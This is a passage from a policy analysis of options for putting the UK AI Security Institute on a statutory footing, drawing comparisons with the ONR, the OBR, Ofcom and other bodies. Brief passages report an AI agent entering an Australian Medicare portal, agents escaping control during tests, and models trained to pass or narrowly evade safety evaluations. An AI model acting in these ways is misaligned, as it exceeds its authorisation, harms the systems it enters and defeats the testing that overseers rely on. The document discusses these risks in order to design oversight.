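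In September 2026 the ONR told the Chancellor, John Healey, that it supported the Commission, had formed a group to coordinate the regulators and had revised its guidance on safety cases, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). That month it also published a policy clarifying that "relevant good practice" is a concept its inspectors use and not a legal requirement.

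The government accepted all the recommendations in March 2026 and made the ONR lead regulator. It announced a Nuclear Regulation Bill in May, and plans to give the ONR a statutory objective to support growth, climate and national security goals. This partly conflicts with the advice after Fukushima to separate the regulator from the promotion of nuclear power. The case for the new objective is that a safety regulator is blamed for accidents but rarely for power stations that are never built, which biases it towards caution. A regulator dedicated to frontier AI would have the same bias, and ministers who wanted AI investment would probably propose a similar remedy.

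Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone of the University of Sussex dispute the case for reform in *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (Policy Brief, 2026). They argue that it relies on assumptions, plays down the safety risks and may be driven more by the needs of Britain's nuclear submarine programme than ministers admit. So far the ONR has continued to criticise companies publicly. In the annual report in October, its chief inspector found the industry safe overall but kept EDF's Hartlepool power station under "significantly enhanced" attention, according to *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026).

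The reforms are behind schedule. By the end of September, the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations (Wangmo, 2026, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*). Some promised clarifications, including on how to define risk, were more than 90 days late. In late November the government still aimed to finish by the end of 2027 (Bradstock, 2026, *UK Races to Rewrite Nuclear Rules by 2027*), but under its own plan the Commission is not due to be fully working until summer 2028.

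## A duty to assess and publish without power to enforce: the Office for Budget Responsibility

Unlike the ONR, which can stop work on a power station, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) has no enforcement powers. It produces the official forecasts for Britain's economy and public finances. A Chancellor can reject its conclusions, but Chancellors still plan their Budgets around its forecasts. AISI would need similar influence if Parliament made it an assessor without enforcement powers.

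George Osborne, then Chancellor, set up the OBR in 2010, and Parliament gave it a statutory footing a year later. Its first chair, Robert Chote, told MPs that it was meant to end over-optimistic Treasury forecasts of the budget deficit, according to the Treasury Committee's *The OBR* (2026).

### What the Act requires and forbids

The *Budget Responsibility and National Audit Act 2011* makes the OBR a legal person and gives it one main duty, "to examine and report on the sustainability of the public finances". At least twice a year it must forecast the economy and the government's finances. Once a year it must assess whether the government is meeting its own fiscal targets, how accurate past forecasts were, and whether the public finances are sustainable in the long run.

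The OBR has "complete discretion" over how it does this work, provided it is objective, transparent and impartial. The Treasury writes a Charter for Budget Responsibility, which the House of Commons must approve. The Charter can set when the OBR reports, but not which methods it uses. The OBR must publish its reports, lay them before Parliament and send copies to the Treasury. The Commons Treasury Committee has a veto over who leads the OBR.

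The Act gives the OBR a right to any information it reasonably needs from ministers or departments, and officials must explain that information if asked. Chote's successor, Richard Hughes, told MPs that both of them had relied on the legal framework when they needed to, especially to get information.

The OBR must take account of the government's policies, but "may not consider what the effect of any alternative policies would be". It cannot, for example, estimate what an opposition party's tax plan would raise. Chote said that 42 of the world's 55 or so fiscal watchdogs recommend policies, but the OBR does not. This restriction keeps it out of party politics, but its main forecast sometimes has to include things that few people expect, such as the inflation-linked rises in fuel duty that governments repeatedly announce and then cancel.

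Parliament could not sensibly copy that rule for AI if it required AISI to accept developers' promises. The OBR itself now has more freedom. Hughes told MPs that in recent years it had gained an explicit right to replace the government's departmental spending plans with its own, more realistic estimates.

### A forecast from July to October 2026

The Chancellor chooses the date of the Budget and normally gives the OBR at least ten weeks' notice. The OBR first forecasts what would happen if the government changed no policies. The Treasury then sends its proposed tax and spending measures, and the OBR checks the estimated cost of each one and adds the measures' effects to the forecast. The OBR's *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) gives the dates for the latest Budget.

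| Date | The Treasury | The OBR |
|---|---|---|
| 20 July | | Gives the incoming Chancellor an early assessment |
| 31 July | Announces the Budget date | |
| 18 September | | Sends the Chancellor its forecast without new policies |
| 25 September | Sends a draft package of measures | |
| 2 October | | Sends a rough forecast that includes the package |
| 9 October | Sends final measures that could affect the whole economy | |
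| 16 to 20 October | Sends its remaining decisions | Sends its final economic forecast and a near-final fiscal one |
| 22 October | | Finishes the forecast and gives a near-final report to the Chancellor and a list of named officials and advisers |
| 28 October | The Chancellor presents the Budget | Publishes the report |

The OBR's *Forecast methodology* explains that the OBR publishes its forecast as soon as the Chancellor finishes speaking. The Treasury publishes its own costings, and the OBR states whether it accepts each one as "reasonable and central". In October it could not certify one costing because the Treasury had changed the details after the deadline.

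In Chote's time, the OBR had only six staff working on the economic forecast and relied on the equivalent of 125 full-time staff in tax, welfare and other departments. A three-person committee makes the final judgements. A statutory AISI could similarly use test results from other government bodies, or from developers, and still take responsibility for the conclusion.

The OBR's draft forecasts stay private, so ministers can consider options before announcing them, but people in government can also describe the drafts selectively. In November 2025 government sources told Bloomberg that a better forecast had let ministers drop plans for an income tax rise. After the Budget, with the Treasury's agreement, the OBR released figures from its earlier drafts, which showed little change after 31 October. David Miles, one of the committee's three members, told MPs that the OBR wanted to "set the record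 straight", according to City AM's *OBR chief hits out at ‘misconceptions’ in Treasury briefings*.

For the October 2026 Budget, the Treasury asked to see only one forecast without new policies, whereas the OBR's *Autumn 2024 timetable 30 October* (2024) listed two. The OBR reported that it had received all the information it wanted and come under no pressure to change its conclusions. It also publishes a log of its contacts with ministers and their advisers. AISI could publish a similar log of its contacts with developers, who would also want to see its findings in draft.

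### A Budget without a forecast

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, then Chancellor, announced large permanent tax cuts without an OBR forecast. The Treasury had refused to publish one, although the OBR had produced shorter reports at short notice six times before, according to Civil Service World's *Treasury refuses to publish OBR forecast alongside emergency minibudget*.

Cunliffe (2022), then a deputy governor of the Bank of England, reported that the pound fell by about 4% against the dollar that day. The interest rate on long-term government bonds rose by 0.3 percentage points. Many pension schemes had invested in funds that used borrowed money to hold these bonds. As bond prices fell, the funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September the Bank launched an emergency scheme to buy up to £65 billion of bonds. According to City AM's *Truss and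 Kwarteng did not brief BoE on mini-budget*, the government had not told the Bank its plans in advance.

The missing forecast probably made investors more nervous, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the tax cuts. Long-term rates had already risen by about 0.2 percentage points the day before, when the Bank announced its interest rate decision, and the pension funds' borrowing made the fall in bond prices much worse.

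The OBR had written a first draft of a forecast and described it in a note to Kwarteng dated 5 September. The public did not see the note until July 2023, when the Information Commissioner, who enforces freedom of information law, ordered its release. In *FOI Information on preparatory work for the mini budget*, Hughes (2023) told the MP who had requested the note that the commissioner had found the case "finely balanced".

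Kwarteng had not broken the 2011 Act, which required two forecasts a year, not one for every major announcement. In HM Treasury's *Growth Plan and OBR Forecast* (2022), a letter to the Treasury Committee's chair, he pointed out that a forecast in October and another in the spring would meet the requirement. An AI institute whose only duty was to publish an annual report could likewise fulfil that duty and still have nothing to publish on the day a dangerous model came out.

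The Budget Responsibility Act 2024 now requires the Treasury to ask the OBR for a forecast that includes any "fiscally significant" measure before a minister announces it to the Commons. The Charter sets the size at which a measure counts as significant. If the Treasury does not ask, the OBR must notify the Treasury Committee and publish its own costing as soon as it reasonably can. Temporary measures in response to an emergency are exempt.

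The OBR still cannot delay an announcement, but ministers can no longer avoid its scrutiny by choosing not to request it.

### The Budget report that came out early

On 26 November 2025, just under an hour before Rachel Reeves was due to present her Budget, the OBR accidentally made its report available online. The BBC (2025) explained that people could guess the web address because it followed the same pattern as those of earlier reports. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) found signs that someone had used software to try the address every 60 to 90 seconds for hours at a time. Reuters began reporting the contents six minutes after the first successful attempt. People then downloaded the full report at least 24,701 times.

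The NCSC found that the website was badly configured and found no evidence of hostile activity. The same flaw had let people open the previous report before its publication in March 2025, apparently without anyone at the OBR or the Treasury noticing. On 1 December an investigation report described the early release in November as the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history, and Hughes resigned as chair.

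The Treasury published the next forecast on the government's main website, GOV.UK, in March 2026. James Murray, then a Treasury minister, said the OBR had requested this (Murray (2026), in *Budgets*). The Treasury's review argued that the arrangement would not reduce the OBR's independence, because the Treasury would see nothing earlier than it already did. That is probably true, but the OBR still had to ask the department it scrutinises to publish its report. In June the OBR announced interim arrangements that used both GOV.UK and its own website.

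A leak from AISI could do more harm than a leaked Budget report. An early copy of an assessment might show criminals how to defeat a model's safeguards, and could move a developer's share price. If AISI left the Cabinet Office, its new leaders would have to ensure that a much smaller organisation could protect this information.

### A scientific body that does not regulate

In a joint position paper of September 2024, the Tony Blair Institute proposed an independent, non-regulatory AISI, which would have a similar role. It would develop ways to test frontier models, promote international standards and support outside assessments of developers' safety practices. The paper compared AISI with the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, which is not a regulator. It argued that developers work with AISI because they trust its expertise, and that making it a regulator would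 undermine that trust.

The paper warned against a half-measure. It argued that the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a government advisory body, had been less effective because ministers never made it independent as they had intended. It suggested the National Data Guardian as a possible model. The Guardian is a statutory adviser on the use of patients' information who issues guidance but leaves enforcement to others.

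According to *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* (Margetts, McBride and Mökander, 2024), staff of Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and Scale AI contributed to the paper. These companies had an interest in keeping AISI from becoming their regulator, though that does not make the argument wrong. The paper still supported making developers' voluntary safety commitments legally binding, accepted that a separate regulator might eventually be necessary, and noted the option of giving ministers interim powers.

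A developer can ignore an assessor that has no power, as the business committee pointed out in November 2026. The trust argument is weaker than it was in 2024, because Washington's request interrupted AISI's access in September 2026 even though AISI had no regulatory powers.

The OBR cannot enforce its assessments, but Chancellors respond to its Budget forecast in detail because it comes out on the day they announce their decisions and investors read it before lending to the government. *The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026) cites evidence that watchdogs of this kind reduce governments' borrowing costs, which gives a Chancellor a financial reason to cooperate.

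The OBR's long-term report on risks to the public finances looks 50 years ahead and has much less effect. Hughes told MPs that the government's response had shrunk from more than 100 pages to a "cursory" 10 to 20, with no parliamentary debate. In September 2026 the Treasury Committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* called on ministers to make time for a debate. The same experts write both reports under the same Act, so expertise and independence cannot explain the difference in effect.

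An AISI report would therefore have most influence if it came out when a developer was launching a model and if someone the developer depended on acted on it. Corporate customers, insurers and government buyers could do this, but none of them has as much influence over an AI company as lenders have over a government.

### Four clauses for an AI institute

An Act that gave AISI a role like the OBR's might contain these clauses:

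1. **Duty.** The institute must assess the risks that frontier AI models pose to public safety, and must do so objectively, transparently and impartially. It may not recommend whether a developer should release a model.
2. **Access.** Before releasing a frontier model in the UK, a developer must give the institute access to the model, its own test results and any explanation the institute reasonably needs.
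3. **Publication.** The institute must publish a general assessment twice a year and an assessment of each frontier model on the day of its release. It may leave out details that would help an attacker.
4. **Response.** The developer must publish a reply to each assessment on the same day. Within 30 days, the minister must tell Parliament what the government will do about any serious risk, or why it will do nothing.

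The duty would need a definition of "frontier model" that does not go out of date. Parliament could leave the definition to a charter that the Commons approves, as it did with "fiscally significant". The Act should also let AISI test what happens when a safeguard fails, even if the developer promises that the safeguard will hold.

AISI would have to avoid reducing its findings to one number. The OBR publishes the margin by which the government is on course to meet its targets, and that margin moves with every forecast. Davies (2026), in *headroom on the headroom*, argues that Chancellors treat each change as a "war chest" or a "black hole", and raise or cut public investment accordingly. The Treasury Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, blames Chancellors for leaving themselves such thin margins. An AI developer could similarly train a model to score just below a published danger level. The 2011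 Act requires the OBR to explain its main assumptions and risks in each report, and applying the same rule to AISI would make it harder for a single score to dominate its reports.

The access clause is the part of the OBR's legislation that Parliament could not copy for AISI. It covers information held by the government, which AISI can mostly get already, while the information AISI needs belongs to private companies. Unlike a minister who withheld figures from the OBR, the head of a Californian company would not have to explain a refusal to Parliament. AISI's clause would therefore need a penalty for refusal, such as a fine or a ban on selling the model to public bodies. The Act could let a court or a minister impose the penalty so that AISI does not become a regulator.

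Even with a strong access right, AISI might have more disputes over information than the OBR does. Chote told MPs that access to information is more contested in countries where the watchdog only checks the government's forecast instead of producing the official one. AISI would be in that weaker position, because developers would test their own models and AISI would check their work.

The publication clause could borrow the safeguard from the 2024 Act. If a developer released a frontier model without telling AISI, AISI would have to notify a select committee and publish its own assessment as soon as it reasonably could. It could not take the ten weeks the OBR normally gets, so it would need something like the MHRA's rolling review.

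### The right to publish advice to ministers

These clauses would cover AISI's formal reports, but not its private warnings to ministers. The Food Standards Agency, a non-ministerial department, has broader protection. The Food Standards Act 1999 lets it publish the advice it gives ministers, along with other information it holds. The agency must first consider whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest in publication.

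Parliament created the Food Standards Agency after the crisis over BSE, or "mad cow disease", when many people no longer trusted the agriculture ministry to protect consumers while also promoting farming. Ministers who want both AI investment and AI safety have a similar conflict.

The OBR must publish its reports, so nobody can pressure it to withhold them, though its drafts remain private. The Food Standards Agency can choose whether to publish its advice, so ministers could try to talk it out of publishing, but they cannot forbid it. With a right like the Food Standards Agency's, AISI's directors could have published their November letter about losing control of AI without waiting for Andy Burnham to agree.

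The food agency's staff are civil servants, so Parliament could give AISI's specialists a right to publish while keeping them in the civil service. It could give the right to a named office holder in the Cabinet Office. However, ministers might ask for less written advice if they expected it to be published. AISI would also need a stricter exception than the food agency's for secret intelligence and for flaws that a developer had not yet fixed.

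### Making ministers and developers reply

The 2011 Act does not require ministers to reply to the OBR, which may be one reason its long-term report gets so little attention. The Climate Change Act 2008 does require a reply to the Climate Change Committee, an independent body that reports to Parliament each year on progress in cutting emissions. The government must lay its response before Parliament, and ministers who reject the committee's advice have to say so.

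For AI, the developer's reply would matter more, because the developer decides whether to release the model. A company that had to respond publicly to a warning from AISI could still launch, but its customers would know what it had decided to ignore. If the model later helped someone carry out an attack, the reply could also be used as evidence against the company in court.

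## Giving the task to an existing regulator or a new AI authority

Britain could regulate frontier AI without turning AISI into a statutory body. Parliament could give the powers to an existing regulator, share them among several or create a new authority, and leave AISI in the Cabinet Office to do the testing. Ministers have not chosen between these options. In a September letter to the business committee, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was still examining how existing institutions needed to respond to AI and was ruling nothing out.

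### How Ofcom took on online safety

Ofcom, the communications regulator, is the obvious candidate because Parliament has already given it a difficult job involving American technology companies. It replaced five smaller regulators of broadcasting, telecoms and radio in 2003. Like the ONR, it is a statutory corporation with its own staff. Ministers appoint the chair and the other non-executive board members, who choose the chief executive with the minister's approval. Since DSIT's abolition, Ofcom and AISI have dealt with different ministers.

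The Online Safety Act 2023 requires social networks, search engines and pornography sites to assess and reduce the risk that users will encounter illegal content or that children will encounter harmful content. Ofcom writes the codes of practice and enforces the duties.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| April 2019 | The government proposes a regulator for online harms |
| December 2020 | Ministers confirm that it will be Ofcom |
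| March 2022 | The government introduces the bill |
| October 2023 | The Act becomes law |
| December 2024 | Ofcom publishes its first codes |
| March 2025 | The duties on illegal content take effect |
| October 2025 | Ofcom issues its first fine under the Act |

Ofcom took three and a half years to get from the online safety bill to a fine, nearly two of them after the Act passed. It started hiring long before it had any powers, and when the Act became law it had about 350 people working on online safety, more than three times AISI's number of technical specialists. The NAO reported in 2023 that Ofcom expected to spend £169 million on the new regime by March 2025, money that companies would eventually repay through fees.

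Much of the delay came from the codes. Ofcom had to gather evidence, consult on drafts and send the codes to ministers before Parliament saw them. Ministers can order changes in some circumstances. Mark Harper, a former Conservative minister, had this history in mind when peers debated AI regulation in June 2026. He wanted a short Act and warned against still discussing the legislation in seven years' time (Hansard, 2026).

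A frontier AI regime could be put in place faster than the online safety regime. Ofcom estimated that more than 100,000 online services fell under the Online Safety Act 2023, whereas only a handful of companies build frontier models, and AISI already knows most of them. But Ofcom would still have to write rules, consult on them and hire staff, so giving it the task would probably take longer than a minister might hope.

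### Grok and the limits of the 2023 Act

Parliament wrote the Online Safety Act mainly for services where people post things for others to see. The Act covers a chatbot if users can share its output with one another on the service, if it searches several websites or databases, or if it can generate pornography. The MP Iqbal Mohamed was therefore partly wrong when he complained to the Commons in December 2025 that Britain had no enforcement mechanism for information that AI tools provide (Hansard (2025)), though chatbots that did none of these things fell outside the Act at the time.

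The gap mattered within weeks. In January 2026 people were using Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children, and many of the images appeared on X, Musk's social network. Ofcom contacted X urgently and on 12 January opened a formal investigation into, among other things, whether X had assessed the risks before changing its service, as the Act requires.

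Ofcom could investigate X because X is a social network. In February it said it could not investigate how the separate Grok app created illegal images, because of the way the Act applies to chatbots. Whether the law covered the same model from the same group of companies therefore depended on where people used it. That month the government promised to bring all chatbots under the illegal content duties.

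Extending those duties would not make Ofcom a frontier AI regulator, because they concern what a chatbot shows its users. A model that can break into a hospital's computers may never show anyone an illegal image. It may also be most dangerous while only the developer's staff are using it, when there is no public service for Ofcom to regulate.

### What Ofcom could bring to frontier testing

Ofcom already has the closest British equivalent to the power AISI lacks to compel companies to provide information and allow testing. Under section 100 of the Online Safety Act, it can require a company to hand over information, or to let Ofcom staff watch remotely as its algorithms run or perform a test Ofcom has specified. Parliament could extend this to frontier models with fairly small changes to the wording. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue,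 whichever is greater, and senior managers can face prosecution over breaches of information requests. In serious cases Ofcom can ask a court to order payment firms to stop dealing with a service, or internet providers to block it.

Ofcom's experience with foreign companies is mixed. It issued its first fine under the Act, £20,000, to the American message board 4chan for ignoring a request for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in a federal court in Washington, arguing that a British regulator had no authority over an American company. The large AI developers would be easier to deal with, since they have British offices, customers and government contracts to protect, but they also have closer ties to the White House, as the episode in September showed.

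Ofcom would contribute less to the testing itself. Its codes recommend measures such as age checks, moderation teams and complaints procedures, which it can judge by what happens to users. AISI's specialists have to judge a model's dangers before anyone uses it. If Ofcom tried to recruit its own specialists, Britain could end up with two weak teams.

### Sharing the job among existing regulators

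Under the government's point-of-use policy, existing regulators already deal with most AI. In the June debate the minister, Liz Lloyd, said this was because they understand their sectors, including the risks to consumers and the state of competition. In January 2026 the government had asked 19 of them to publish plans for enabling safe AI. Harper and another Conservative, Nick Markham, also opposed a single AI regulator, and Markham thought one body could not cover everything from health to defence.

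That argument is strong for AI that screens job applicants or reads X-rays, but weaker for the risks AISI studies. The Bishop of Hereford said in the same debate that regulating by sector was insufficient when the risks experts warn about are not specific to any sector. Chris Holmes, the Conservative peer who had called the debate, asked what happens in a field with no competent regulator, and frontier AI development is such a field.

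The government has since proposed using one shared system for part of the problem. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider how to use the regime in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. They would also look at the risk of AI systems escaping human control.

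The bill updates 2018 regulations that require operators of essential services to protect their computer systems. It creates no central regulator. About a dozen bodies share the work, and each organisation deals with the one for its sector.

| Organisation with an incident | Regulator |
|---|---|
| Hospital trust in England | Health Secretary |
| Water company in England | Environment Secretary, through the Drinking Water Inspectorate |
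| Electricity network | Energy Secretary and Ofgem, the energy regulator |
| Airport | Transport Secretary and the Civil Aviation Authority |
| Cloud provider or, under the bill, a large IT contractor | The data protection regulator |
| Large data centre, under the bill | Ofcom and a Secretary of State |

As introduced, the bill requires a first notice of a serious incident within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, both copied to the NCSC. AISI has no formal role in this reporting system, but the October announcement gave it the separate job of working with the NCSC on how to respond when AI agents cause an incident.

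These regulators oversee the likely victims of an AI incident, but not the companies that make the models. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into a government Medicare portal in Australia. If it had got into a British hospital's system, the hospital would have had to report the breach. But the hospital might not have noticed it, and OpenAI would have held the records of what its agent had done. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks pointed out that the Australian breach took months to detect and disclose (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). She thought the value of compulsory reporting would depend on which organisations it covered and how the law defined "frontier" and "incident".

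Regulators could partly close this gap under the bill by designating a company as a critical supplier to an essential service. An AI developer whose model helped run a water network might qualify, but one that lost control of an agent during a test probably would not. A simpler amendment would require frontier developers to report serious incidents directly to the NCSC and AISI. The business committee has said it will assess the new protections against the evidence in its inquiry. There is some urgency, as Burnham told MPs that the NCSC had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined (Byrne).

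Reporting also happens after the event. It would help AISI learn what goes wrong, but it would not give anyone access to a model before release, and the cyber regulators have no reason to want such access.

### The AI Authority in the Holmes bill

Holmes would instead deal with the problem of many regulators by putting a new body above them. Clause 1 of the *Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill [HL]*, which he introduced in the House of Lords in November 2023, would require the Secretary of State to make regulations creating an "AI Authority". His February 2026 paper, *The Urgent Need for UK AI Legislation*, described its job as coordinating regulators, finding gaps between them and monitoring systemic risks. The authority would also accredit independent auditors, and companies would have to let these auditors examine their systems.

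The Authority would have a weaker statutory basis than Ofcom or the ONR, whose Acts specify who sits on the board and who appoints them. None of the bill's nine clauses sets up a board or a budget. The minister would settle these matters in regulations, which a later minister could rewrite the same way, so Parliament would have much less say than it did for those two regulators. The bill also does not give the Authority the task of testing frontier models. Holmes designed it mostly for people who encounter AI when they apply for a job or a benefit, so it would need AISI, or a similar body, to tell it which models were dangerous.

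The bill reached its third reading in the Lords in May 2024, according to Westminster Brief, and fell when Parliament dissolved for the election. Holmes reintroduced it in March 2025 without getting any further.

The idea has since gained support from a select committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called in September for an AI Act and a new regulator, because many bodies deal with some of AI's harms but none coordinates them. The committee also objected that developers can pass legal liability on to the smaller organisations that use their systems. It wanted the regulator to cover the whole AI supply chain, according to Woollacott's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (2026). Such a regulator would cover developers, whom the cyber regime mostly does not reach. But it would also have to deal with discrimination,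 privacy, facial recognition and deepfakes from its first day, and frontier testing could easily become one small team among many, as building safety did inside HSE.

### Powers for the Home Secretary in the Sobel bill

Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who chairs that committee, presented a separate bill on 8 September to ban superintelligent AI. It creates no regulator. In the text published by ControlAI, the campaign group behind the proposal, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* gives its powers to "the Secretary of State", defined as the Home Secretary.

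The Home Secretary would keep a register of the main suppliers of computing power for AI, who would have to record which customers used it, how much they used and, where known, what for. Inspectors could enter premises and require a company to give them access to any AI system, so that they or experts engaged by the Home Secretary could test it. Inspectors could also forbid the company to watch the test or keep the test's design. This is a clever provision, because a developer that knows what the test contains can train its model to pass.

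If the Home Secretary reasonably believed that a model's dangerous skills posed a material risk to national security, they could order the developer to stop or change what it was doing for up to six months, even if it had broken no law. To renew the order, they would have to give Parliament written reasons. This is the only proposal discussed here that would clearly let someone stop the launch of a model due for release in four days.

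ControlAI's text does not mention AISI, though AISI's staff would be the natural experts to engage. The Home Secretary could also use regulations to give enforcement to another "public authority", but would remain responsible for it. That clause suits a body with its own legal identity, such as Ofcom, better than it does a team in the Cabinet Office.

The bill is a poor general law for frontier AI for two reasons. It treats cyberattack ability as a forerunner of superintelligence, so a developer that deliberately made its model much better at hacking, as many do to find and fix weaknesses, could commit a crime carrying a life sentence. The offences also do not apply to work done wholly abroad, where most frontier development happens. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers, including a former head of the civil service,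 have asked Burnham to support the bill. Sobel used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher introduce a bill after a short speech, and such bills rarely become law without the government's help.

### AISI tests and another body enforces

Under all of these options, AISI would provide the expertise and someone else would enforce the rules. AISI would test a model and send its findings to the enforcer and the developer. After the developer replied, the enforcer would decide whether to demand changes, impose a fine or delay the release. The developer could appeal to a tribunal. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent peer and engineer, proposed a version of this in the June debate, except that he would make AISI a statutory body. It would advise on whether AI designed by AI was safe to use, and ministers would turn that advice into law.

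Giving the task to another body would partly address the Tony Blair Institute's concern that developers would trust AISI less if it became a regulator. Lloyd told peers that Anthropic and OpenAI had strengthened their safeguards after AISI's findings, with no enforcer involved. But developers would trust AISI less once its findings could lead to a fine. Their lawyers would treat a visit from AISI as the first stage of a case against them, even if another body issued the final order.

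Britain already divides responsibility for telecoms security this way. The Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 requires telecoms companies to protect their networks. The NCSC supplies technical advice, Ofcom monitors the companies and can fine them, and ministers decide whether a supplier is too risky to use.

The case of the Chinese equipment maker Huawei shows how these roles fit together. In January 2020 ministers decided to allow Huawei a limited part in Britain's 5G networks. In May American sanctions threatened its chip supply, and the NCSC reassessed the risk. In July ministers reversed their decision and told companies to remove Huawei's 5G equipment by the end of 2027. Expert advice had changed government policy within about two months, but the Act did not pass until November 2021, and companies received binding orders only in October 2022.

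The 2021 Act does not appoint anyone to settle a dispute between the NCSC and Ofcom. Ofcom's view prevails on enforcement because it holds the power, and the NCSC can only try to persuade it or complain to ministers. In practice they can avoid most disputes, because Ofcom must take into account a government code of practice, drawn up with the NCSC's help, that sets out detailed security measures and dates for completing them. A company that disagrees with Ofcom's decision can appeal to the Competition Appeal Tribunal.

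A code like this would be harder to write for frontier AI, which still lacks an accepted standard for test results. AISI and the enforcer would therefore have to argue about individual models, often within days. AISI might judge that a model could seriously help an attacker, while the enforcer found the evidence too thin to survive an appeal. Both might be right by their own standards, because evidence that reasonably worries a scientist may not be enough to prove the risk legally.

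Parliament would need to decide in advance what happens after AISI makes a serious finding. The Act could make such a finding delay a release automatically for, say, 14 days, unless the enforcer lifted the delay and published its reasons. The enforcer would keep the final decision but could not ignore a warning by doing nothing. AISI would then hold a small enforcement power, since its finding alone could stop a launch for two weeks, and developers would want the right to challenge that finding.

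## Statutory objectives, steers and directions

An Act would have to set the body's objectives, regardless of who tests frontier models and who enforces the rules. Ministers would also want ways to change the body's priorities later without another Act. The table ranks the usual instruments by legal force, from strongest to weakest.

| Instrument | What the body must do | Who can change it | Example |
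|---|---|---|---|
| Primary objective | Pursue it in all its work | Parliament | Promoting competition for consumers' benefit |
| Binding direction | Obey | A minister, within limits set by the Act | Directions to HSE and the ONR |
| Power to modify codes | Rewrite a draft code as instructed | A minister, on listed grounds | Ofcom's online safety codes |
| Secondary objective | Pursue it where the primary objective allows | Parliament | Growth and competitiveness, for financial regulators |
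| Duty to "have regard" | Consider a matter, then decide | Parliament | The growth duty |
| Strategic steer | Consider it, but need not follow it | A minister, at any time | The 2025 steer to the competition regulator |

A weak instrument can still have a large effect if the minister who uses it also controls the body's budget and appoints its chair.

### What Parliament writes into the Act

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a non-ministerial department that reviews mergers and investigates monopolies, has a primary duty to promote competition for the benefit of consumers. A minister who wants a regulator to pursue a new objective normally needs a new law. In November 2026, for example, the government introduced a bill that would give Ofgem a consumer protection objective (End Fuel Poverty Coalition, 2026, *Energy Independence Bill introduced into Parliament*). A narrow objective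 is also hard to interpret broadly, which is one reason the OBR has stayed out of arguments about which policies are best.

A public body may pursue a secondary objective only where it is compatible with the primary one. Since 2023 Britain's two main financial regulators have had a secondary objective to support the economy's growth and international competitiveness. They may not let banks become unsafe to achieve it, but if two rules would protect customers equally well, they should prefer the one that is better for growth.

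The growth duty, which has applied to certain regulators since 2017, is weaker. They must "have regard" to promoting economic growth, meaning they must genuinely consider it but may decide that something else matters more. The National Audit Office's *Regulating for growth* (2026) found that 71% of the 56 regulators it surveyed had taken specific steps because of the duty. Ofgem told the auditors that the duty had contributed to its decision to bring forward £28 billion of investment in the electricity grid.

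These were the regulators' own accounts, which the auditors did not check. The business department had no definitive list of the regulators the duty covers, and only 18 responded when it asked for voluntary reports in 2024. The auditors could not tell whether the duty had affected growth.

The Regulating for Growth Bill would give leading regulators, including HSE, a stronger statutory mandate to prioritise growth without undermining their core functions, according to the UK government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026). It would also give ministers a statutory power to issue steers defining what growth means for each regulator. In September the Chancellor was still promising to deliver the bill. The King's Speech contained no AI bill, according to *King's Speech 2026* (2026) by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

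The growth duty applies to regulatory functions, so it would probably not cover an AISI that only tested and published. If Parliament let AISI restrict a model's release, ministers could try to add that power to the list of functions the duty covers.

### Did the 2025 steer change the CMA's casework?

Ministers have issued steers to the CMA since it opened in 2014. They published the latest, the UK government's *Strategic steer to the Competition and Markets Authority* (2025), on 15 May 2025. In it, they remind the CMA to exercise its functions independently, then ask it to consider "pro-growth and pro-investment interventions" when choosing which investigations to open and which remedies to impose. They also ask it to avoid duplicating the work of competition regulators abroad and to report each year on how it has applied the steer.

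Much of the change at the CMA came before the steer. In December 2024 it let the mobile networks Vodafone and Three merge on conditions that included investing in their network, a type of remedy it had traditionally been wary of. In January 2025 ministers replaced its chair, which probably signalled what they wanted more clearly than any policy paper. The CMA's *Annual Plan 2025 to 2026* (2025), published seven weeks before the steer, already had "drive growth" in its full title. In May 2026 the government credited the CMA with 18 months of reform, which dates the start to about November 2024.

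The government listed faster decisions, earlier contact with businesses and more targeted use of powers as reforms, but it did not name a case that the CMA had decided differently because of the steer. A steer of this kind mainly affects which cases a regulator opens, and an investigation that never starts leaves little to examine. The steer therefore probably confirmed a change that other pressures had begun, but nobody outside the CMA can say how many cases it affected.

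Besides issuing steers, ministers plan a Competition Reform Bill that would give the CMA's board a role in major merger decisions, which an independent panel now leads.

A steer to AISI could look just as harmless. Suppose a minister had asked the institute to avoid duplicating tests by allied governments. When the White House asked in September 2026 to test new models first, AISI's leaders would have had a written reason to wait, even though the minister had not mentioned any particular model.

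### Orders to Ofcom, HSE and the ONR

Under the Online Safety Act, ministers can publish a statement of strategic priorities, to which Ofcom must have regard. They first did so in July 2025. They can also direct Ofcom to change a draft code of practice, but only for exceptional reasons relating to national security, public safety, public health or relations with a foreign government.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Fourteenth Report on the Secretary of State's functions under the Communications Act* (2026), which covers the year to 19 December 2025, lists the priorities statement and two draft codes on protecting children, but no direction to change a code. Parliament learns of such directions slowly. Ministers are supposed to report on each 12-month period, but the ninth report came out in February 2014 and the tenth in July 2021.

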